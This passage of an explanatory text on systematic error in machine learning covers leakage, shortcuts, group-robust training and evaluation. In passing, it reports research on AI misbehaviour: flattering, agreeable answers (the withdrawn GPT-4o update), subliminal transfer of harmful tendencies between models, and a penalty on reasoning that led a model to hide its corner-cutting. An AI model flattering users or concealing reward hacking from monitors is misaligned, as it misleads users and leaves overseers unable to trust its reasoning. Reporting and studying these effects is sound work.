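People also tend to prefer answers that agree with them. Mrinank Sharma and colleagues analysed a public collection of preference labels in 2023 and found that matching the user's views was among the best predictors of which answer people chose. In 2025, Myra Cheng and colleagues published experiments in which participants rated flattering answers about personal conflicts as higher quality, even though those answers made them less willing to make peace with the other person. The same year, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, because its answers had become too flattering and agreeable.

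In all these cases the label accurately records what someone preferred at the time. But as with health spending, the developer wants to know something else, such as whether the answer was correct or helped the person. Developers can reduce the effect of length by comparing answers of similar length, or by estimating the effect and subtracting it. To measure the effect of agreement, they can show people the same factual question twice, with the user expressing opposite opinions, and offer the same two answers each time. If people's preferred answer changes with the user's opinion, their labels partly measure agreement.

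## Preparing and splitting the data

A team can spoil good data while preparing it for training, often through leakage, which gives the model information during development that it won't have in real use. Leakage usually makes the test score too high, so the team mistakes the fault for good performance.

Kapoor and Narayanan (2023), in *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science*, gathered 22 reviews from 17 scientific fields that had found leakage affecting a total of 294 papers. Their list, on Princeton University's *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science* page, had grown to 648 papers in 30 fields by its latest update in May 2024. These totals can't show how common leakage is, because they cover only fields where someone has looked for it. One review found problems in 18 of 122 neuroimaging papers, another in 156 of 171 papers on law. Most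 reviewers read the papers but not the code, so they probably missed some cases.

### Choosing features before the split

A simulation in a standard statistics textbook shows how large the error can be. It has 50 cases, split evenly between two classes, and 5,000 features (recorded facts that the model may use) whose values are random numbers. The features are unrelated to the classes, so any model will be wrong about half the time on new cases.

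The analyst first picks the 100 features that correlate most strongly with the class across all 50 cases. The model then gives each case the class of its most similar neighbour. The analyst tests the model by *cross-validation*, which means splitting the data into, say, five parts and testing on each part a model trained on the other four. The average error over 50 runs of the simulation was 3 per cent.

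With 50 cases, the correlation between a random feature and the class has a standard deviation of about 1/√49, or 0.14. Among 5,000 such features, the 100 with the strongest correlations will reach roughly 0.3 or more by chance. These correlations come from all 50 cases, including those later used for testing. In ten cases drawn at random from the 50, the chosen features still had an average correlation of about 0.28 with the class, when it should have been zero.

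The correct order is:

1. Divide the cases into parts.
2. Set one part aside and choose the 100 features using only the others.
3. Train the model on those other parts.
4. Predict the classes in the part set aside.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 for each part and average the errors.

The chosen features will differ from round to round. In the held-out data, their correlation with the class now averages about zero, and the estimated error returns to about 50 per cent.

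Averaging 50 runs did not remove the error, so it is a bias in the statistical sense. But unlike the bathroom scale's 2 kg error, it shrinks when each study has more cases. With 5,000 cases, the standard deviation of a chance correlation would be only 0.014. An excellent score from data with far more features than cases is therefore suspicious.

To confirm suspected leakage, the analyst can shuffle the labels and rerun the whole procedure, including feature selection. Shuffled labels leave nothing to learn, so a score that stays well above chance points to leakage. *Overfitting to Predictors and External Validation* describes gene studies with fewer than 100 samples and thousands of features, which Ambroise and McLachlan re-examined in 2002. In one of these studies, the leaky procedure could reach zero error even with shuffled labels.

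### Which preparation steps leak most

The same order applies to any step that learns from the data, such as rescaling a feature by its average and standard deviation. In *On the cross-validation bias due to unsupervised preprocessing*, Moscovich and Rosset (2019) showed that even steps that ignore the labels can make the score substantially too high or too low. They also found that seven of 20 papers in *Science* that cross-validated a predictive model had preprocessed all the data first. The textbook, however, makes an exception for early screening that ignores the labels, because it gives the chosen features no unfair advantage.

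Two recent studies measured how much various kinds of data leakage matter in practice. *Not All Data Leakage Is Equal* (Sharma, 2026) used eight datasets, and *Which Leakage Types Matter?* (Roth, 2026) used up to 2,047. Both compared the AUC of leaky and clean versions of the same analysis. AUC is given here in points out of 100.

| Mistake | Average change in AUC points, Sharma | Average change in AUC points, Roth |
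|---|---|---|
| Rescaling all the data together | −0.01 | 0.0 |
| Filling gaps with medians from all the data | −0.11 | Not tested |
| Choosing features with all the labels | +1.93 | +1.8 where features were numerous for the number of cases, otherwise negligible |
| Target encoding with all the labels | +2.42 | +2.1 |
| Keeping the best of ten model configurations by test score | Not tested | +4.0 |

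Target encoding replaces a category, such as a postcode, with the average outcome of the cases in it. If a postcode has two people and the analyst calculates the average before splitting the data, half of each person's value comes from their own outcome. Sharma did this with random categories that couldn't predict the outcome, and the AUC of logistic regression still rose by 5.9 points with about two cases per category and by 0.6 points with fifty.

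Leakage explains only part of Roth's 4.0-point gain. The comparison was with a configuration picked at random, so some of the gain, and probably most of it on large datasets, came from choosing a better model. The near-zero results for rescaling don't refute Moscovich and Rosset, because those results are averages over ordinary datasets, and the danger is greatest with few cases and many features. Fitting every step on the training data alone takes little extra work, so there is no good reason to skip it. Someone checking a finished study should start with the steps that used labels, refit them without the test cases, and see how far the score falls.

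### Civil wars that seemed predictable

Kapoor and Narayanan tested how leakage had affected research on predicting civil wars. Political scientists had reported that complex models, such as random forests (which combine many decision trees), far outperformed logistic regression. A search for recent work found 124 papers, 12 of which predicted civil war, used a separate test set and shared all their code and data. Four of the 12 contained leakage, and they were the only ones that claimed an advantage for complex models. Correcting the leakage eliminated the advantage in three of them and reduced it in the fourth, by Wang, from 0.14 to 0.01 in AUC, which ranges from 0 to 1.

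The preprint *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science* (2022) explains what went wrong in a 2016 paper by Muchlinski and colleagues. More than 95 per cent of the values in the 2016 paper's test set were missing, and 70 of the 90 variables had no values there at all. Muchlinski and colleagues filled the gaps with a program that used both the training data and the test labels, which recorded whether a war had broken out. The program therefore gave the peaceful test cases values similar to those of peaceful countries in the training data.

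For example, the invented figures for farm exports clustered in a narrow range for peaceful cases and spread widely for wars. A random forest can learn that a value in that range means peace, but logistic regression can't, because its predicted risk only rises or only falls as a variable increases. The leak therefore favoured the random forest, the more complex model.

Two published critiques of the paper had missed the error, and it remained in the revised code that Muchlinski and colleagues released in reply. A reader could have suspected it because the filled-in values separated war from peace much more cleanly than the recorded ones did. Filling the gaps again with a program that has no access to the test labels confirms it. The corrected scores still come from a test set that is almost entirely filled in, so they are a poor measure of how predictable civil wars are, but they do remove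 the evidence that random forests predict them better.

### The same people on both sides

Suppose a hospital has ten tissue images from each of 100 patients and puts a random fifth of the images in the test set. For any test image, the chance that the same patient's other nine images are all in the test set too is about 0.2⁹, or one in two million. Almost every test image therefore comes from a patient who also has images in the training set, and a model can score well by recognising the patient, which won't help it with new patients.

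*Auditing Data Leakage in Whole-Slide Image Multimodal Benchmarks* (2026) found that some models' training data included more than 90 per cent of the patient cases in the tests used to evaluate them. One model was 3 to 8 percentage points more accurate on questions about patients it had trained on than on questions about other patients. Easier questions could explain part of that gap, although it appeared across cancer types and kinds of question. *Data Leakage in Visual Datasets* (2025) reports a similar problem with copied images, with overlaps of up to 10 per cent between popular image tests and the collections used for early training. These overlaps usually raised scores but sometimes lowered them when the copies had different labels.

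Analysts can also create duplicates. If sick patients are rare, a team may copy their records to balance the classes, and doing so before the split puts copies of the same record in both the training and test sets. Duplicates raise the test scores of flexible models most, because these models can memorise individual cases. When Sharma copied a fifth of the test cases into the training data, the AUC rose by 2.6 points for random forests and 0.7 for logistic regression.

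*On the Evaluation Protocol of Gesture Recognition for UAV-based Rescue Operation* (2026) lists the usual signs of the leak as very high accuracy, very smooth progress during training, and hardly any confusion between classes. A team can confirm the leak by keeping each person's records on one side of the split, searching for near-copies across it, and testing again. Splitting by person isn't always right, though, because a phone that learns its owner's handwriting should be tested on new samples from the same owner.

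### Features recorded after the outcome

Some features are legitimate facts about a case but didn't exist when the model would have needed them, like the reminder letters in the loan example. *Diagnostic Codes in AI Prediction Models and Label Leakage* (Ramadan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) examines a common medical version. American hospitals give each stay diagnostic codes for billing, and staff finalise them only after the patient leaves or dies. Using only these codes from 180,640 patients, the researchers predicted death in hospital with an AUC of 0.97 to 0.98. The strongest predictors included cardiac arrest, brain death and a meeting about palliative care.

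The documentation for this public database warns that the codes are assigned after discharge. Even so, 37 of 92 studies that used the database to predict events during a hospital stay included the codes as features. The review doesn't show how much the codes inflated each study's score. Some codes record conditions that doctors knew about on arrival, such as diabetes, and most models had other inputs.

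A model like this passes an ordinary test because the test cases contain the same late codes. The problem is visible in the list of its most important features, several of which read like descriptions of the outcome. The team should then find out when each value entered the record and retrain the model using only values available at the time of prediction. If the database lacks those times, as this one does, the safe choice is to drop the codes and use diagnoses from earlier stays.

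### Test cases from the wrong time or population

If a bank splits five years of loans at random, the model can train on loans from 2025 and be tested on loans from 2023. Its training data can then reflect a recession or a change in interest rates that had not yet happened when the test loans were made. Roth compared random splits with splits by date and found that random splitting added an average of 2.3 AUC points in 14 datasets with real dates. It added almost nothing where conditions had stayed the same.

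The test cases can also be too easy. Kapoor and Narayanan cite a study of autism that left out borderline cases. Suppose a model classifies 95 per cent of clear cases and 60 per cent of borderline ones correctly, and a fifth of real patients are borderline. Its true accuracy is 88 per cent, but its measured accuracy would be 95 per cent on a test that excludes borderline cases. Kapoor and Narayanan count excluding such cases as leakage, though many researchers would call it selection error, since the model receives no information it shouldn't have.

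Errors in preparing and splitting the data often first show up as a drop in the model's score as soon as it is used on newer cases or at another site. A team can check for this before release by training on earlier years and testing on later ones, or by holding out one whole hospital for testing. It should also compare the test cases with the target population and count the people each exclusion rule removed.

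### Confounding, colliders and Simpson's paradox

Leakage makes a model look better than it is. Other mistakes in preparing and exploring data lead people to misread a real relationship. Whether the misreading harms a prediction depends on how someone uses that misreading.

In *confounding*, a third factor influences both of the things an analyst compares. In this made-up example, smoking raises the risk of heart disease, coffee has no effect, and coffee drinkers smoke more:

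coffee ← smoking → heart disease

| People with heart disease | Coffee drinkers | Others |
|---|---|---|
| Smokers | 120 of 600 (20%) | 40 of 200 (20%) |
| Non-smokers | 20 of 400 (5%) | 40 of 800 (5%) |
| Everyone | 140 of 1,000 (14%) | 80 of 1,000 (8%) |

An insurer that doesn't know who smokes can correctly predict more heart disease among coffee drinkers if they smoke more than other people. But if smoking explains the difference, a doctor who tells patients to give up coffee won't lower their risk. The prediction also fails if the model is used in a country where coffee drinkers smoke no more than other people. Analysts can detect confounding by checking whether a relationship shrinks or disappears within groups defined by an earlier common cause, such as smoking. Randomly assigning people to drink coffee or not is the most reliable check, because it breaks the link between coffee and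 smoking.

Accurate predictions can be dangerous when people act on them as if they were causal. In 2015, Rich Caruana and colleagues described models that had learned that pneumonia patients with asthma were less likely to die. The pattern was real, because hospitals often sent these patients straight to intensive care. Sending them home as low-risk would have deprived them of the treatment that lowered their risk.

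A *collider* is something that two factors both influence. Looking only at cases with one value of it can create a relationship between factors that are unrelated, as with Berkson's hospital patients. Suppose 1,000 people apply to a firm, which hires everyone who has experience, a high test score or both:

experience → hired ← test score

| | High score | Low score |
|---|---|---|
| Experienced | 250 hired | 250 hired |
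| Inexperienced | 250 hired | 250 rejected |

Among all applicants, half of the experienced people and half of the inexperienced people have high scores. Among staff, half of the experienced people have high scores, but all of the inexperienced people do. A model trained on staff records therefore predicts scores correctly for staff but wrongly predicts that inexperienced applicants will score higher than experienced ones. Experience does not make people worse at the test, whether they are applicants or staff.

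Analysts can cause this error by filtering rows or by adding a "control" variable that the other two variables affect. A relationship that appears only after such a step is suspect. Recalculating it on the unfiltered data, including the rejected applicants, shows whether the filter created it.

Simpson's paradox is the reversal described earlier for two hospitals. With numbers, it looks like this:

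| Patients who survived | Hospital A | Hospital B |
|---|---|---|
| Mild cases | 196 of 200 (98%) | 760 of 800 (95%) |
| Severe cases | 640 of 800 (80%) | 140 of 200 (70%) |
| Everyone | 836 of 1,000 (84%) | 900 of 1,000 (90%) |

Someone who knows only which hospital a patient is in should predict better survival at B. But a patient choosing a hospital should prefer A, if the two hospitals' patients are alike apart from severity, because severity was present before the choice of hospital. A predictor that leaves out severity is less precise, and its predictions become consistently too high or too low if the hospitals' mix of patients changes.

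If an effect changes sign when the analyst adds a variable, the paradox may be present, and a table by subgroup can confirm it. But comparing subgroups can also mislead. If one hospital's surgeons caused more complications than another's, comparing only patients with the same complications would hide part of the harm. The table doesn't show which events came first, so the analyst has to learn that from another source.

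### Gaps that carry information

The simplest ways to handle missing values are to delete incomplete records or fill the gaps with an average. Both work tolerably if the gaps are random. Sharma's near-zero result for medians came from data with 20 per cent of the values removed at random, so it is not evidence of how medians perform when the gaps have a cause.

Suppose doctors order a blood test for the 200 of 1,000 patients who look most ill. Of these, 60 die, as do 16 of the other 800. Dropping the records without a test result raises the death rate in the data from the true 7.6 per cent to 30 per cent. Filling in the missing results with the average makes 800 fairly healthy people look as ill as a typical tested patient.

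A better approach is to add a column that records whether the patient had the test, and to fill the gaps using training data only. The model can then learn that untested patients rarely die. This helps only while doctors' testing habits stay the same. If the hospital starts testing everyone, a model that relied on this column alone would predict a 30 per cent risk for every patient. Ramadan and colleagues found a similar pattern in one of their models, where a code for a scratched cornea was an important feature. They offer a possible explanation, which is that staff record such minor injuries when a patient is stable enough for them to be noticed.

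When gaps in the data are informative, the share of missing values differs between people with different outcomes or between sites. A team can measure how informative the gaps are by training a model only on which values are missing. An AUC clearly above 0.5 means that the gaps carry information.

Gaps are hardest to handle when they depend on the missing value itself. If loan applicants with large debts leave the debt question blank, the bank can't estimate their debts reliably from people who answered, even people with the same job and income. A column marking the blanks may improve the bank's predictions of default, but the debts remain unknown. The bank has to look up the debts of a random sample of these applicants in another source, such as a credit register.

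## Training the model

The training procedure's inductive bias can cause systematic error even when a team has collected, labelled and prepared its data well. This bias determines which model training produces when several fit the data equally well. Most procedures favour simple, common patterns. These are often the right ones, which is a large part of why training works, but the same preference also leads models to rely on shortcuts.

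### Why training favours shortcuts

Most models learn by gradient training. A program makes a prediction for each example and measures its error, called the loss. It then adjusts each of the model's internal numbers slightly in the direction that lowers the average loss, and repeats these steps many thousands of times.

Suppose a model has to tell sick people's X-rays from healthy people's. The label is +1 for sick and −1 for healthy. Each image has a faint shadow with a value of 0.2 × label, so the shadow is always right. It also has a bold printed letter with a value of +1 or −1, which matches the label in 95 per cent of images. The model's score is

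score = *a* × shadow + *b* × letter

and both weights start at zero. With the usual loss for this kind of task, the first adjustment to each weight is proportional to the average of label × feature. This is 0.2 for the shadow and 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.9 for the letter, so the letter's weight grows 4.5 times as fast. The letter's values are also five times as large, so it contributes 22.5 times as much to the score. Where the two disagree, the model follows the letter and gets the answer wrong.

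Further training may not correct this. Each example changes the weights in proportion to the probability that the model still gives to the wrong answer. Once the model uses the letter to classify 95 per cent of the images confidently, those images have little effect, and most of the remaining change comes from the other 5 per cent. In this two-weight model, those exceptions would eventually shift the weights towards the shadow. But a large network can memorise the exceptions one by one, which leaves little error to push it towards learning the shadow.

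Whether a feature counts as simple depends partly on the network's design. Mikołajczyk-Bareła and Grochowski describe research in which many image networks classified pictures with conflicting cues, such as a cat with an elephant's skin, by texture instead of shape. *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson, 2022) reports that a standard network followed shape in 21.4 per cent of such cases. Training on pictures with altered textures raised this to 81.4 per cent, but accuracy on ordinary photographs fell from 76.0 to 60.3 per cent. Texture is useful evidence in ordinary photographs, so relying on it is an error only when it doesn't match the object.

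### X-ray models that recognised the source

Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, several teams reported models that detected the disease in chest X-rays almost perfectly. Many of these teams had taken their positive and negative images from different sources. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) built a similar dataset, with 408 positive images from scientific papers and websites and 112,120 negative images from one American hospital.

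They tested their network on held-out images from these collections and on images from hospitals in the Valencia region of Spain. The fuller account in DeGrave's *Auditing the Reasoning Processes of Medical-Image AI* (2024) reports an AUC of 0.992 on the first test and 0.76 on the second. Guessing scores 0.5, so the network lost nearly half of its advantage over guessing. Simpler networks did no better at the new hospitals.

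The researchers mapped the pixels that most affected the network's predictions. The maps often highlighted the edges of the image, the shoulders, and the letters that mark a patient's left or right side. To test whether these features mattered, the researchers replaced the letter on one negative image with the letter from a positive one. The network's estimated chance of COVID-19 rose from about one in a million to about 50 per cent. Only about four in 1,000 random patches of the same size had as large an effect. In another negative image, moving the shoulders to the top corners, where they tend to appear in the positive images, multiplied the network's estimated odds of COVID-19 by more than 600.

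Cropping the images to remove the letters didn't improve performance at new hospitals, probably because the network could use other shortcuts instead. Better data did help. DeGrave and his colleagues compared two networks trained on Spanish images and tested on the first collection. The network whose positives and negatives were gathered at different times and partly at different hospitals had an AUC of 0.70. The network whose positives and negatives came from the same hospitals over the same period had an AUC of 0.80, with about a twentieth as many training images.

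Testing at another hospital can miss a shortcut that also works there. In both of the main datasets, a larger share of men than of women had COVID-19, and the networks could recognise a patient's sex from an X-ray. A network could therefore use sex as evidence of disease and keep part of its score at the new hospital.

Researchers can also search a dataset for a particular shortcut before training on it. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* describes models that respond to only one kind of feature, such as sharpness. If such a model can separate positive from negative images, the dataset contains that shortcut. The method detected differences in sharpness and contrast in COVIDx, a public collection assembled by computer scientists, but not in three collections curated by medical professionals. Those three may still contain other kinds of shortcuts.

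### Average and worst-group accuracy

*Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2019) introduced Waterbirds, a dataset for studying shortcuts under controlled conditions. Each image shows a bird cut out of a photograph and pasted onto a new background. The model must classify the bird as a waterbird or a landbird, and 95 per cent of the training images show a waterbird against water or a landbird against land.

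| Training images | Water background | Land background |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 1,057 | 56 |
| Landbirds | 184 | 3,498 |

After ordinary training, a network classified 97.3 per cent of test images correctly on average, with each group weighted by its share of the training data, but only 60.0 per cent in its worst group, waterbirds on land. That group had 56 training images, 1.2 per cent of the total, so getting 40 per cent of it wrong lowers the weighted average by less than half a point. The problem was also not visible in training accuracy, because the network had classified every training image correctly.

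Sagawa and colleagues changed what the network was trained to minimise. Ordinary training minimises the average loss over all examples, in which a small group hardly counts. Their method, *group distributionally robust optimisation* (group DRO), chooses the internal numbers θ that give

min over θ of [max over groups *g* of (average loss of θ on the training examples in *g*)]

Suppose model A has a loss of 0.05 on a group with 99 per cent of the examples and 2.0 on a group with the other 1 per cent, while model B has a loss of 0.15 on both. Ordinary training would select A because its average loss is lower (0.07 versus 0.15). Group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO) would select B because its largest group loss is lower (0.15 versus 2.0). In practice, the group DRO algorithm repeatedly gives more weight to the groups with the highest current loss.

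The new objective had a limited effect on its own, because a network that has memorised every training image has almost no loss left to reduce in any group. Worst-group accuracy rose only to 76.9 per cent on Waterbirds and stayed at 41.1 per cent on CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs in which the model has to recognise blond hair. The researchers then made memorising harder, either by penalising large weights or by stopping training early. On Waterbirds, group DRO reached 84.6 per cent with the penalty and 86.0 per cent with early stopping. Ordinary training fell to 21.3 and 6.7 per cent under the same restrictions, since a network that can't fit every image fits the smallest group worst.

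### Retraining the last layer

A network that relies on backgrounds may still have learned to recognise birds. When Kirichenko and colleagues tested one such network on the same birds against plain grey, its worst-group accuracy rose from 73.8 to 93.7 per cent. The network's last layer computes a weighted sum of the features that earlier layers detect, and its weights on the background features were too large.

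Their repair, *deep feature reweighting*, has three steps:

1. Train the network in the ordinary way.
2. Discard its last layer and keep the rest unchanged.
3. Train a new last layer on a small set with equal numbers from every group, so that the background no longer predicts the bird.

The table shows what each method needs and how accurate it was in Kirichenko and colleagues' comparison. These accuracies differ from those above because training settings vary between papers.

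| | Ordinary training | Group DRO | Last-layer retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group labels needed for training | None | For every training example | For a small balanced set |
| Waterbirds, worst group | 74.9% | 91.4% | 92.9% |
| Waterbirds, average | 98.1% | 93.5% | 94.2% |
| CelebA, worst group | 46.9% | 88.9% | 88.3% |

More recent comparisons are less favourable to last-layer retraining. In *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations* (2026), group DRO usually did better, probably because it can change the whole network and learns from all the training data. But it often needed several hundred passes through the data, compared with a few for last-layer retraining, and its gains for small groups came with lower confidence, and sometimes lower accuracy, on large ones. Two other methods, RR-ClArC and CFKD, usually improved accuracy more than either group DRO or last-layer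 retraining. RR-ClArC penalises a network for responding to the shortcut, and CFKD trains it on generated counterexamples.

Last-layer retraining does especially badly when the shortcut never fails in the training data. *Superclass-Guided Representation Disentanglement for Spurious Correlation Mitigation* (2025) reports that the method's worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was 89.7 per cent when 95 per cent of the backgrounds matched the type of bird, and 48.2 per cent when all of them did. If the retraining images also include no birds on the wrong background, they provide no evidence of which features to trust. Hameed, Nanfack and Belilovsky (2024) found in *Not Only the Last-Layer Features for Spurious Correlations* that the network can also lose useful features before the last layer, and that retraining on features from all the layers gave better results on several tests.

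Both methods require the team to already know about the shortcut. *Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples* (2025) points out that it is often unclear where the group labels would come from, and that the groups become very small when there are several shortcuts. If three independent shortcuts each fail in 5 per cent of images, all three fail together in one image in 8,000. Some methods train without group labels, but the comparison in *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness* (2025) still used them to choose the final version of every model. A team with no group labels should therefore expect worse results than the published ones.

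Rough knowledge of the groups can still help. On CelebA, where the shortcut is the person's sex, Sagawa and colleagues replaced the labels for sex with labels for lipstick and added four irrelevant attributes, such as glasses. Worst-group accuracy was 78.9 per cent, against 86.7 per cent with the correct groups and 37.8 per cent with ordinary training.

Even high worst-group accuracy doesn't prove the shortcut is gone. *BiasFlow* (2026) notes that the earlier layers may still encode it, so it could return if someone reuses those layers for another task. A team that can collect examples in which the shortcut fails should do that first, as DeGrave and his colleagues did, because the training methods need such examples anyway.

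### How a skew in the data can grow

A model can also exaggerate a real pattern in its training data. In 2017, Jieyu Zhao and colleagues trained a model to describe what people in photographs were doing. Women made up 67 per cent of the people cooking in the training photographs. In the test, the model labelled the cook as a woman 84 per cent of the time.

A model can exaggerate an imbalance in its training data even if it estimates every probability correctly. Suppose 70 per cent of the cooks in the data are women, and a blurred photograph shows someone cooking but gives no other clue. The correct probability that the cook is a woman is 0.7. If the model has to give the likelier answer, it will answer "woman" for every such photograph, so a 70:30 split in the data becomes 100:0 in the answers.

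Most collections mix clear and unclear pictures, so the skew grows less than that. Suppose 600 of 1,000 cooking photographs show the person clearly.

| Photographs | Women | Men | Answers "woman" | Answers "man" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 420 | 180 | 420 | 180 |
| Unclear | 280 | 120 | 400 | 0 |
| All | 700 | 300 | 820 | 180 |

Choosing the model with the highest accuracy will not prevent this. For the unclear photographs, always answering "woman" is right 70 per cent of the time. Answering "woman" for a random 70 per cent of them would preserve the split but be right only 0.7² + 0.3² = 58 per cent of the time.

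The best repair depends on what people use the answers for. A researcher who wants to know how many cooks are women can add up the model's probabilities instead of counting its answers, which gives 0.7 × 400 = 280 women among the unclear photographs. Zhao and colleagues instead adjusted the answers to a set of photographs together, so that the proportions stayed close to those in the training data. This reduced the amplification by 47.5 per cent on one task and 40.5 per cent on another, with almost no loss of accuracy. But it preserves any skew in the training data, even if the target population is different.

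Language models can amplify patterns in their training data. If "she" follows a certain phrase 70 per cent of the time in that data, a program that always picks the most likely next word will write "she" every time. Picking words at random in proportion to their probabilities keeps the split near 70:30.

### Equal test scores, different models

Sometimes the data and the test can't distinguish a good model from a bad one. In 2020, Alexander D'Amour and colleagues, most of them at Google, called this *underspecification*. A simplified version of Waterbirds shows how it arises. Let "bird" and "background" each be +1 for water and −1 for land, and let the model calculate

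score = *a* × bird + *b* × background, where *a* + *b* = 1

If the background always matches the bird, the score is +1 or −1 whatever the value of *a*, so every such model classifies all the training and test images correctly. When a waterbird appears on land, the score is *a* − *b*. A model with *a* = 0.8 and *b* = 0.2 scores 0.6 and classifies the image correctly, while one with *a* = 0.3 and *b* = 0.7 scores −0.4 and gets it wrong.

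Networks start training from random internal numbers, so the model a team gets can depend on chance. D'Amour and colleagues trained many copies of the same network that differed only in this random start. The copies' accuracy was almost equal on ordinary photographs but varied much more on distorted ones. Copies of a model that detects eye disease also scored alike on the standard test, but their results varied more on images from a type of camera absent from the training data.

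The X-ray study contains a similar pattern. When the researchers repeated the training, the AUC had a standard deviation of 0.006 on the original collections and 0.04 at the Spanish hospitals. Each run also divided the images differently, so the random start may explain only part of this variation.

The resulting error is systematic, even though chance determines which model training produces. A model with *a* = 0.3 will keep misclassifying every waterbird on land, and more training images with matching backgrounds will not change that. Training several copies and comparing them on cases like those expected in use can reveal the problem. The comparison doesn't show which copy is right, so the team also needs correct labels for some of those cases, or a sound reason to prefer one feature over another.

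### Compression and private training

A representative sample can still contain too few examples of some groups for a model to learn about them well. *A Framework for Understanding Sources of Harm* (Suresh and Guttag, 2021) gives the example of a medical dataset on adults aged 18 to 40, of whom perhaps 5 per cent are pregnant. Even if the sampling is perfect, a model trained on this data will probably be less reliable for pregnant people. Two common technical choices can make this worse.

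Developers often compress a model so that it runs faster or fits on a phone. They may remove the internal numbers that seem to matter least, or store all of them with fewer digits. A number that affects only a few unusual cases has little effect on the average loss, so it looks unimportant. Sara Hooker and colleagues reported in 2019 and 2020 that heavy compression barely changed image models' overall accuracy but reduced performance much more on unusual images and underrepresented groups. If compression raises the error rate from 10 to 30 per cent for a group that makes up 1 per cent of cases, and nothing else changes, overall accuracy falls by only 0.2 percentage points.

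Private training is meant to stop a model from revealing facts about the people in its training data. The usual method, based on a guarantee called differential privacy, limits how much any one person's record can affect the model. At each step, the program calculates how each example would adjust the model, scales down any adjustment above a set size, and adds random noise to the total.

Both the shortening and the noise hurt rare cases. Suppose a step uses 990 common examples that each produce an adjustment of length 0.5, and 10 rare ones that each produce an adjustment of length 5 because the model still gets them badly wrong. If the limit is 1 and the adjustments within each group point the same way, the common examples' total stays at 495, but the rare examples' total drops from 50 to 10. Noise with a typical size of 10 is then small compared with the common examples' total but as large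 as the rare examples' total.

In 2019, Eugene Bagdasaryan and colleagues found that private training reduced accuracy more for groups with few examples, including darker-skinned people in a model that classified faces by gender. Some loss is hard to avoid, because a model that can't depend much on any one person's record can't learn much from a handful of people. Collecting more records from the rare group helps. Loosening the privacy limit would also help, but it would weaken everyone's privacy. For both private training and compression, the team should compare error rates by group before and after, because the overall score will barely reflect the damage.

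### Errors inherited from other models

Many systems use one model's output as another's input. Mikołajczyk-Bareła and Grochowski give the example of programs that locate an object in a picture and then pass that part of the picture to a second model to classify. If the first model tends to overlook people in wheelchairs, the second can't correct the mistake, because it never receives those parts of the picture.

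Developers also train models on data that other models have generated. *The (de)biasing effect of GAN-based augmentation methods on skin lesion images* (Mikołajczyk, Majchrowska and Carrasco Limeros, 2022) tested this practice with image generators, which can supply extra pictures of rare cancers. In the real photographs, dark frames were already more common around malignant lesions. The researchers trained two kinds of generator, one on benign and malignant lesions together and the other on each type separately. Someone experienced with such images then inspected 1,000 benign and 1,000 malignant pictures from each source.

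| Pictures with a frame, per 1,000 | Benign | Malignant |
|---|---|---|
| Real photographs | 57 | 251 |
| Generator trained on both types together | 84 | 365 |
| Generators trained on each type separately | 78 | 381 |

Frames became more common in both classes, so malignant pictures were still only four to five times as likely as benign ones to have one. The appearance of the frames changed more. Generated malignant pictures had large round frames or strong dark edges, while the frames in generated benign pictures were almost invisible and never large. A model trained on these pictures could learn that a large frame always means cancer.

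The generators strengthened a common pattern but mostly lost rarer marks. Short hairs, for example, appeared in 45 of the 1,000 real benign photographs but in only 8 and 4 of the images in the two generated sets. When each new model is trained on the previous one's output, repeated losses of this kind can remove rare patterns altogether.

Training classifiers on generated pictures had mixed effects. The researchers trained classifiers on different mixtures of real and generated pictures, added frames to about 7,500 real test photographs, and counted how many diagnoses changed. An average of 129 changed for a classifier trained only on real photographs. Adding malignant pictures from the generator trained on both types raised the average to 223, but adding them from the separately trained generator lowered it to 59. Mikołajczyk-Bareła and Grochowski are therefore wrong to say simply, in their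 later survey, that training on generated pictures made models less robust. But most of the other mixtures did worse than real photographs alone, so a team should repeat the frame test on its own classifier.

Inspecting generated data doesn't always reveal what a model will learn from it. In 2025, Alex Cloud, Minh Le and colleagues published experiments on *subliminal learning*. They made a language model, the teacher, favour owls and had it generate lists of numbers. They removed anything that wasn't a plain list of numbers, then trained a second model, the student, on the rest. The student named the owl as its favourite animal about 60 per cent of the time, up from 12 per cent before the training. In another experiment, a teacher trained to write insecure computer code passed on a tendency to give harmful answers through its number lists, even after the researchers had removed numbers with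 bad associations, such as 666.

The transfer generally failed when the teacher and the student came from different base models, which suggests that the numbers carried no hidden message that any model could read. Cloud and colleagues proved a result that helps explain this. Suppose both models start with the same internal numbers, and the teacher's training shifts them by a small amount *d*. On any input, the teacher's output then differs from the student's by about *Jd*, where *J* records how sensitive the output is to each internal number. A small training step towards the teacher's output shifts the student's numbers in the direction *J*ᵀ*Jd*. The part of this step that lies along *d* is proportional to

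*d* · *J*ᵀ*Jd* = |*Jd*|²

which can't be negative. Imitating the teacher on any subject therefore tends to move the student towards the teacher in general, and never directly away from it. If the models start from different numbers, this argument doesn't apply.

Filtering the teacher's text for unwanted content is therefore not enough when the teacher and student come from the same base model. Developers can use a teacher from an unrelated base model, and should test the student for the teacher's known faults.

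### Faults in the training signal

Programming mistakes can also make training reward the wrong behaviour. In 2019, Daniel Ziegler and colleagues at OpenAI described a training run in which a bug reversed the sign of the reward, so the language model received the highest reward for the text people rated lowest. The team had told raters to give very low marks to sexually explicit writing, so the model soon wrote nothing else, and more training would only have strengthened the error.

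A misplaced penalty can be harder to notice because the results may look like an improvement. Google reported in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (October 2026) that it had accidentally applied a penalty for cutting corners on tasks to a model's written reasoning. Corner-cutting that the model openly discussed fell by 61 per cent, but the share it didn't mention rose from 11.2 to 36.4 per cent.

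## Evaluating the model

A test of a trained model can be wrong in a consistent direction, so that faulty models pass or good ones fail. Adding questions doesn't help if they have the same fault. This matters most for benchmarks, the standard tests that many developers use to compare models, because one mistake can distort every model's score.

### Wrong reference answers

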